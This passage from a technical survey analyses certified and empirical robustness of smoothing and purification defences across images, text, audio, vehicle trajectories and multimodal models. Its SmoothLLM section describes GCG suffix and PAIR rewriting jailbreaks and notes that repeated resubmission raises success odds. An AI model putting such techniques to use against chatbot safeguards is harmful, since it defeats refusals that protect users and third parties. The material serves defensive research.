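Taking fewer denoising steps saves time. Huang and colleagues use five instead of DiffPure's 100, and the frequency calculations add little time. DBLP instead uses consistency distillation, which trains a new model to go from a noisy image almost directly to a clean one. The training examples contain attacks generated against a classifier, so the model learns to remove them along with the noise. Edge maps of the incoming image help the model keep outlines that fast denoising would blur.

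*DBLP* reports about 0.2 seconds per image and 94.8% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 1.6 points below the undefended classifier. It is faster than DiffPure, but purifying 100 copies one after another for a vote would still take about 20 seconds. One-shot denoising takes 0.055 seconds per copy on ImageNet, but that figure comes from large batches, and a single image may take longer.

DBLP compresses the image into a shorter code and adds noise to the code, so a vote over that noise certifies robustness to changes in the code, not in the original image. To certify robustness to pixel changes, the defender would have to add Gaussian noise to the image before compression and take the edge maps from the noisy copy. The proof would then hold, but the model would receive images unlike those it was trained on, and its clean accuracy might fall.

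### Faster certification

Using fewer copies is the simplest way to save time while keeping the guarantee. Cutting DiffSmooth from 10,000 outer copies to 500 on ImageNet reduces purification time from 553 seconds to about 28. Clean accuracy hardly changes, but at σ = 0.25 the largest radius that a unanimous vote can certify falls from 0.80 to 0.55.

A defender who needs only the majority label can also stop early, because once one label has 51 of 100 votes, the remaining copies can't change the winner. If that label gets 90% of the votes, this happens after about 57 copies on average. Running the copies in large batches reduces the saving.

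Stopping early is harder when the defender wants a certified radius, because the usual confidence bound assumes a number of copies fixed in advance. Checking the bound repeatedly and stopping when it looks favourable makes false certificates more likely. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* credits Voracek (2024) with using confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold simultaneously for every number of copies, so the defender can stop at any point without exceeding the stated chance of error. The paper also mentions a 2024 method that trains a model to predict the vote counts, which is faster but has no formal guarantee.

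Laplace-bridged smoothing saves time because it runs the classifier only once and samples from a predicted distribution. The reported speedup is nearly tenfold on ordinary hardware and up to 494-fold on a Raspberry Pi 4 and an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, small computers that can't process many noisy copies of an input in parallel.

This shortcut loses the usual guarantee because its confidence bound doesn't cover the difference between the predicted vote and the real one. The method assumes that the classifier's internal features change linearly with the noise, ignores correlations between the outputs when converting them to label probabilities, and adds uncertainty about the classifier's weights that isn't present in the real vote. Linearity is a strong assumption on CIFAR-10, where noise with σ = 0.25 moves an image about as far as the typical distance between two different pictures. With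 a diffusion purifier in front of the classifier, the assumption would have to hold for the purifier as well.

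## Experiments on text, audio and other inputs

The voting defence makes copies of an image by slightly changing every pixel value, but words can't be changed by a small numerical amount. Defences for text therefore mask, delete or replace some of the words or characters in each copy, and a language model can purify the copies by filling the gaps. Audio and recorded movements are numerical, so Gaussian noise still works for them.

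### Proofs for masked words

Attacks on text are usually limited by the number of words they may change. This is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two texts of equal length differ. If a random mask hides every changed word, the result is identical to the same mask applied to the original text, so the attacker can influence only the copies in which a changed word is visible.

Suppose a text has 40 words and the defence masks 36 of them in each copy. A single changed word is visible in 10% of the copies, and at least one of five changed words is visible in about 43%. If the correct label gets 95% of the votes on the original text, five changes can't reduce its share below 52%. For a text of j words with k left visible and d changed, the share of copies that the attacker can influence is

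Δ = 1 − C(j − d, k) / C(j, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

As with images when noise is added before purification, the proof holds for any purifier and classifier that receive only the masked copy. It covers replaced words but not inserted or deleted ones, which change the length of the text. Certifying even one changed word requires hiding it in more than half of the copies, so the masking rate must be above 50%. For two changed words, the rate must be above about 70%.

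### MaskPure

In *MaskPure*, Gietz and Kalita (2024) make 11 copies of a text, mask 30% of the words in each, and use BERT, a small language model, to predict the missing words. A separate BERT classifier labels each refilled copy, and a vote over these labels decides the final label. The classifier needs no further training, but Gietz and Kalita fine-tune the mask-filling model on ordinary text from each dataset.

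They tested the method on 1,000 news items from AG News, which the classifier sorts by topic. The DeepWordBug attack alters characters within words, and TextFooler replaces words with synonyms from a list of 12 or 50 per word. Both search greedily for changes that lower the correct label's score. Accuracy in percent depended strongly on how the defence turned its 11 answers into a score:

| Defence | Clean | DeepWordBug | TextFooler, 50 synonyms | TextFooler, 12 synonyms |
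|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.9 | 37.1 | 16.5 | 29.5 |
| MaskPure, averaged confidences | 95.6–96.3 | 68.9 | 53.5 | 63.9 |
| MaskPure, share of votes | 95.6–96.0 | 79.2 | 69.3 | 76.3 |
| MaskPure, winner only | 95.6–95.8 | 87.8 | 84.0 | 85.8 |

The winner-only rule gives the most popular label a score of 1 and every other label 0. Apart from ties, it returns the same label as the share-of-votes rule, but its accuracy under the stronger TextFooler attack is 15 points higher. The extra accuracy must come from hiding the vote shares from the attacker. If replacing a word cuts the majority from nine votes to seven, the attacker can learn that the word matters from the drop in vote share, but not from the winner-only score, which stays at 1.

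This resembles gradient masking in image defences. An attacker who ran a private copy of the system could count the votes directly, so 69.3% is a better estimate of MaskPure's robustness than 84.0%. A stronger attack could lower it further. Averaged confidences give the attacker even more information, so the low figures for averaging don't show that it picks worse labels.

With the share-of-votes rule, MaskPure is about as accurate as RanMASK, an earlier defence that masks words without refilling them and has 68.6% accuracy under the same attack. RanMASK needs a classifier trained on masked text for each dataset and masking rate. The main benefit of refilling the words, as of purifying images, is that the defender doesn't have to train a special classifier.

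On 100 IMDB film reviews, the winner-only rule kept 64% accuracy under the stronger TextFooler attack, compared with 0.9% for the undefended classifier. The margin of error for 100 reviews is about 9 points.

MaskPure's certificates are doubtful. Gietz and Kalita report that the median news item is certified against one changed word at masking rates from 10% to 50%, and against two at 60% and 70%. But at the 30% rate used against the attacks, a changed word is visible in 70% of the copies, so the theorem can guarantee the correct label at most 30% of the votes, short of a majority. Every published figure is one word higher than the theorem allows, possibly because of a counting error. The calculation also uses an estimate of the label's share of the votes among copies that show a changed word, where the proof needs an upper limit.

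### Language models that fill their own masks

Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, use one large language model as both purifier and classifier. They ask it to complete the masked text without changing the meaning, then to classify the result. An earlier version, *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023), explains that fine-tuning the model or training a separate denoiser would require access to the model's parameters, which users of many commercial models don't have.

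With Alpaca, an openly available model, the defence had almost no effect on clean accuracy, which went from 89.0% to 90.0% on film-review sentences and from 85.0% to 84.0% on AG News. Masking without refilling lowered clean accuracy to 84.0% on the reviews and 82.0% on the news. Under DeepWordBug, the full defence raised accuracy from 52.0% to 64.5% on the reviews and from 58.5% to 70.0% on the news. All these figures are multiples of half a point, so the tests may have used only 200 texts, and differences of one point could easily be chance.

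The method uses RanMASK's certificate against word replacement. Ji and colleagues report that when the attacker can change 5% of the words, certified accuracy is 11.5% higher than RanMASK's on the reviews and 26.3% higher on the news. These are probably relative gains, since Ji and colleagues elsewhere describe a rise from 57.0% to 64.5% as 13.2%.

The method refills masked words at masking rates up to 60%. Above that, it deletes them, because a model that has to guess most of a sentence often changes its meaning. A certificate for two or more changed words needs a rate of about 70% or higher, so it always comes from copies with words deleted, not refilled. Refilling requires the model to run twice for every copy, once to fill the gaps and once to classify.

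### SmoothLLM

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a chatbot answer a harmful request it was trained to refuse. An attack called GCG creates jailbreaks by adding a suffix of odd-looking characters to the request. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that changing 10% of a suffix's characters could reduce the attack's success rate to below 1%.

SmoothLLM makes several copies of the whole prompt and randomly changes a set percentage of the characters in each. The chatbot answers every copy, and a separate test checks whether each answer is harmful. The defence returns one of the answers that match the majority result. It has no purifier, because the random changes are meant to break the attack and the chatbot can usually still read the request.

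The guarantee is a probability that the defence stops a given attack. It assumes that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if at least k of the suffix's characters change and succeeds otherwise. Suppose a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and SmoothLLM changes 24 characters in each copy. If k is 8, at least 8 of the changes fall in the suffix in 86% of copies, and a vote over ten copies stops the attack 99.9% of the time.

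The image and word-masking certificates cover every attack within a budget, but this one covers only attacks as fragile as the assumption requires. A persuasive request in ordinary language may still work with many misspellings.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption with 500 harmful requests on two chatbots with 7 billion parameters each. They used GCG and PAIR, an attack that rewrites the request in natural language. The success rate didn't drop to zero at any particular number of changes. For GCG on Llama 2, with i random character changes in the suffix, it roughly followed

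success rate = 0.292 · e^(−0.376i) + 0.013

They therefore allow for a probability of up to ε that the attack succeeds despite k or more changes. In the example above, setting ε to 5% reduces the guarantee from 99.9% to 99.6%. The original assumption is too optimistic in this respect, because it gives a stronger guarantee than the measurements support, although Kumarappan and Mehrotra call it overly conservative.

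The revised guarantee may still be too high. The formula requires ε to hold for each suffix separately, but the fitted curve averages over many attacks. If one attack in twenty survived every change and the others survived none, the average would be 5%, but the vote would stop at most 95% of attacks, however many copies it used. Even if the defence has a 99.6% chance of stopping each submission, an attacker who sends the same prompt 100 times has about a 31% chance of succeeding at least once. The tests also assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defence.

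Robey and colleagues report that SmoothLLM resists adaptive versions of GCG, but Ji and colleagues found it much weaker against PAIR. When PAIR attacked the defended system directly, a 13-billion-parameter version of the chatbot Vicuna refused 42% to 56% of harmful prompts with SmoothLLM, compared with 28% without it. With self-denoised smoothing, it refused 58% to 68%, depending on the amount of masking. Masking without refilling reached up to 66%, so refilling gave no clear advantage at the best settings. None of these results against PAIR is certified.

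Robey and colleagues describe the drop in performance on ordinary prompts across four benchmarks as "modest, yet non-negligible". The drop should grow quickly as more characters are changed. In the test by Ji and colleagues, raising the share of changed characters from 15% to 30% cut SmoothLLM's refusals of GCG prompts from 74% to 24%. They explain that the chatbot more often replied that it didn't understand, which their scoring doesn't count as a refusal. The chatbot would presumably also have trouble understanding harmless prompts.

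### Predicting the paths of vehicles

Self-driving cars predict where other vehicles will go from their recent movements, and an attacker can mislead the prediction by driving slightly differently. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to 20 copies of the recorded path and averages the predictions, since they are paths rather than labels that can be put to a vote. It adds the noise either to the positions or to the control inputs, such as acceleration. Noise in the controls is meant to produce copies that a real vehicle could have driven, so it shares some of a purifier's purpose.

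The experiments tested two prediction models, Trajectron++ and ADAPT, on L-GAP, recorded in a driving simulator, and rounD, recorded at German roundabouts. The next table gives the average distance in metres between the predicted and true paths, without retraining. The results are for the noise type that worked best for each model, position noise for Trajectron++ and control noise for ADAPT, at the lowest level tested. The attacks could shift the recorded path by up to one metre.

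| Model and data | Clean, undefended | Clean, smoothed | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | 0.473 | 0.471 | 2.057 | 2.020 |
| Trajectron++, rounD | 0.116 | 0.341 | 6.335 | 2.708 |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | 1.169 | 1.164 | 2.952 | 1.428 |
| ADAPT, rounD | 0.537 | 0.494 | 0.747 | 0.569 |

Clean error stayed the same or fell in three of the four cases, which Schumann and colleagues attribute to smoothing reducing overfitting. In the fourth it nearly tripled, so their description of "at most a marginal reduction" understates the loss, though the increase was only 22 centimetres. That case also had the largest improvement under attack. More noise usually gave worse results. For ADAPT on L-GAP, position noise of one metre raised the clean error to 6.6 metres, more than twice the undefended model's error under attack.

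They don't calculate certificates, and they don't describe averaging the attack over the defence's noise. An attack that did this could do more damage.

### Detecting fake speech

Purification can erase the traces of speech synthesis that a fake-speech detector relies on, because these traces are as subtle as an attack. In *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kayhan and Yan (2026) therefore purify a clip strongly only when it appears to have been attacked. They first purify the clip lightly and measure how far the detector's score for "genuine" falls. If the score falls a lot, they purify the clip strongly. Otherwise, they give the detector the original clip.

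Kayhan and Yan's purifier is an image diffusion model that they fine-tuned on spectrograms, which are pictures of how a sound's frequencies change over time. They leave the detector unchanged. Their method doesn't use voting or provide a robustness certificate, but they compare it with a smoothed detector that averages its scores over noisy copies of the input.

They report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the detector accepts fake clips as often as it rejects genuine ones. The table gives this rate in percent for two detectors, under an ordinary attack that ignores the defence and an adaptive one with the same L-infinity budget:

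| Defence | AASIST, ordinary | AASIST, adaptive | RawGAT-ST, ordinary | RawGAT-ST, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.92 | 64.17 | 21.04 | 23.33 |
| Rounding the sound values | 4.08 | 16.67 | 9.16 | 20.00 |
| Averaging over noisy copies | 18.42 | 32.50 | 10.35 | 20.00 |
| DiffPure on every clip | 9.17 | 26.67 | 9.25 | 14.17 |
| Gated purification | 4.25 | 25.00 | 4.33 | 13.33 |

Gating preserves performance on unattacked clips well. In the main test, AASIST's error rate on these clips was 1.17% without a defence, 1.83% with gating, 4.11% with DiffPure and 14.42% with averaging over noisy copies. As with images, an unmodified classifier can perform poorly on noisy inputs if nothing removes the noise first.

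The adaptive attack removed most of the gate's advantage by keeping the change in score just below the threshold. The gate flagged only about a third of attacked clips, down from more than 90%. The test used 120 fake and 120 genuine clips, and gating's error was lower than DiffPure's by the equivalent of one or two clips. On AASIST, simple rounding did better than both gating and DiffPure.

Even this attack was probably weak, because it used only 20 steps and relied on BPDA, a method that had made DiffPure look much more robust on images than it was. Kayhan and Yan acknowledge that more steps or more random runs might increase the damage, but they did not test an attack that uses the exact gradient.

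The light purification takes 6 to 9 seconds per clip on an RTX A6000, and the strong one takes 24 to 45 seconds. At the light purification's speed, purifying 100 copies for a vote would take at least ten minutes per clip.

### Certificates for features

A multimodal model answers questions about pictures in free text, so its answers are hard to count as votes. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) instead certifies the output of the model's image encoder, the network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called features. The method averages the features over noisy copies of the picture, and the paper proves a lower limit on how similar this average stays to the clean features.

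Let c be the average cosine similarity between the features of a clean image and those of its noisy copies, and let S = (1 + c)/2. After any attack of L2 length ε, the similarity between the smoothed features and the clean ones is at least

2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1

as long as Φ⁻¹(S) is greater than ε/σ. With σ = 0.5 and c = 0.8, an attack of length 0.25 can't reduce the similarity below 0.57. The proof uses the same property of Gaussian averages as the certificate for averaged confidences. It starts from the clean image's features, which a defender who receives an attacked image doesn't have, so it is better suited to measuring robustness on test images than to checking individual inputs.

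To improve the similarity, Xia and colleagues train a small denoiser to act before the encoder and another network to adjust the features afterwards, leaving the encoder unchanged. In a classification test with 50 ImageNet classes and the CLIP encoder, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 37.0% with neither part, 61.5% with the denoiser alone and 72.6% with both. Ordinary randomized smoothing with the same two parts reached 73.3%, so certifying the features lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. These figures aren't comparable with those for all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

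The certificate is much weaker when the possible answers are similar. Without smoothing, CLIP chose a correct caption for 56.1% of COCO photographs. With smoothing at σ = 0.25, only 10.8% were certified at radius 0.25, because a small change in the features can favour another caption.

For complete multimodal models, the only evidence comes from tests with attacks. On 100 pictures, an attack that changed each pixel value by up to 16/255 reduced the caption accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 from 92% to 1%. Smoothing with eight noisy copies restored it to 63% and left accuracy on clean pictures at 92%. On a 224 × 224 picture, an attack of this size can make an L2 change of up to about 24, roughly 50 times the average certified feature radius, so the proof does not cover these results.

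Some of the other attack results probably overstate robustness. In the classification test, CLIP's accuracy was about 86% at L2 budgets of both 0.5 and 16. The attack was designed to move the features away from the clean ones, and one designed to produce a wrong label could have lowered accuracy further.

### Purifying text before masking it

MaskPure and self-denoised smoothing both mask first and purify afterwards, so their experiments don't show how purifying first would perform on text. The masking proof is clearer on this question than the Gaussian proof is for images.

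If a spelling corrector treats each word independently of the words around it, an attacker who changes d words of the input can change at most d words of the corrected text. A defence could therefore correct the spelling once, mask copies of the result and vote, and a certificate for d changed words would still cover changes made before the correction. The corrector might also undo some of the attacker's misspellings, leaving fewer changed words in the text used for the vote.

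A language model that rewrites the whole text has no such limit, because changing one input word can alter every word of the output. A diffusion model that purifies an image before noise is added has the same problem.
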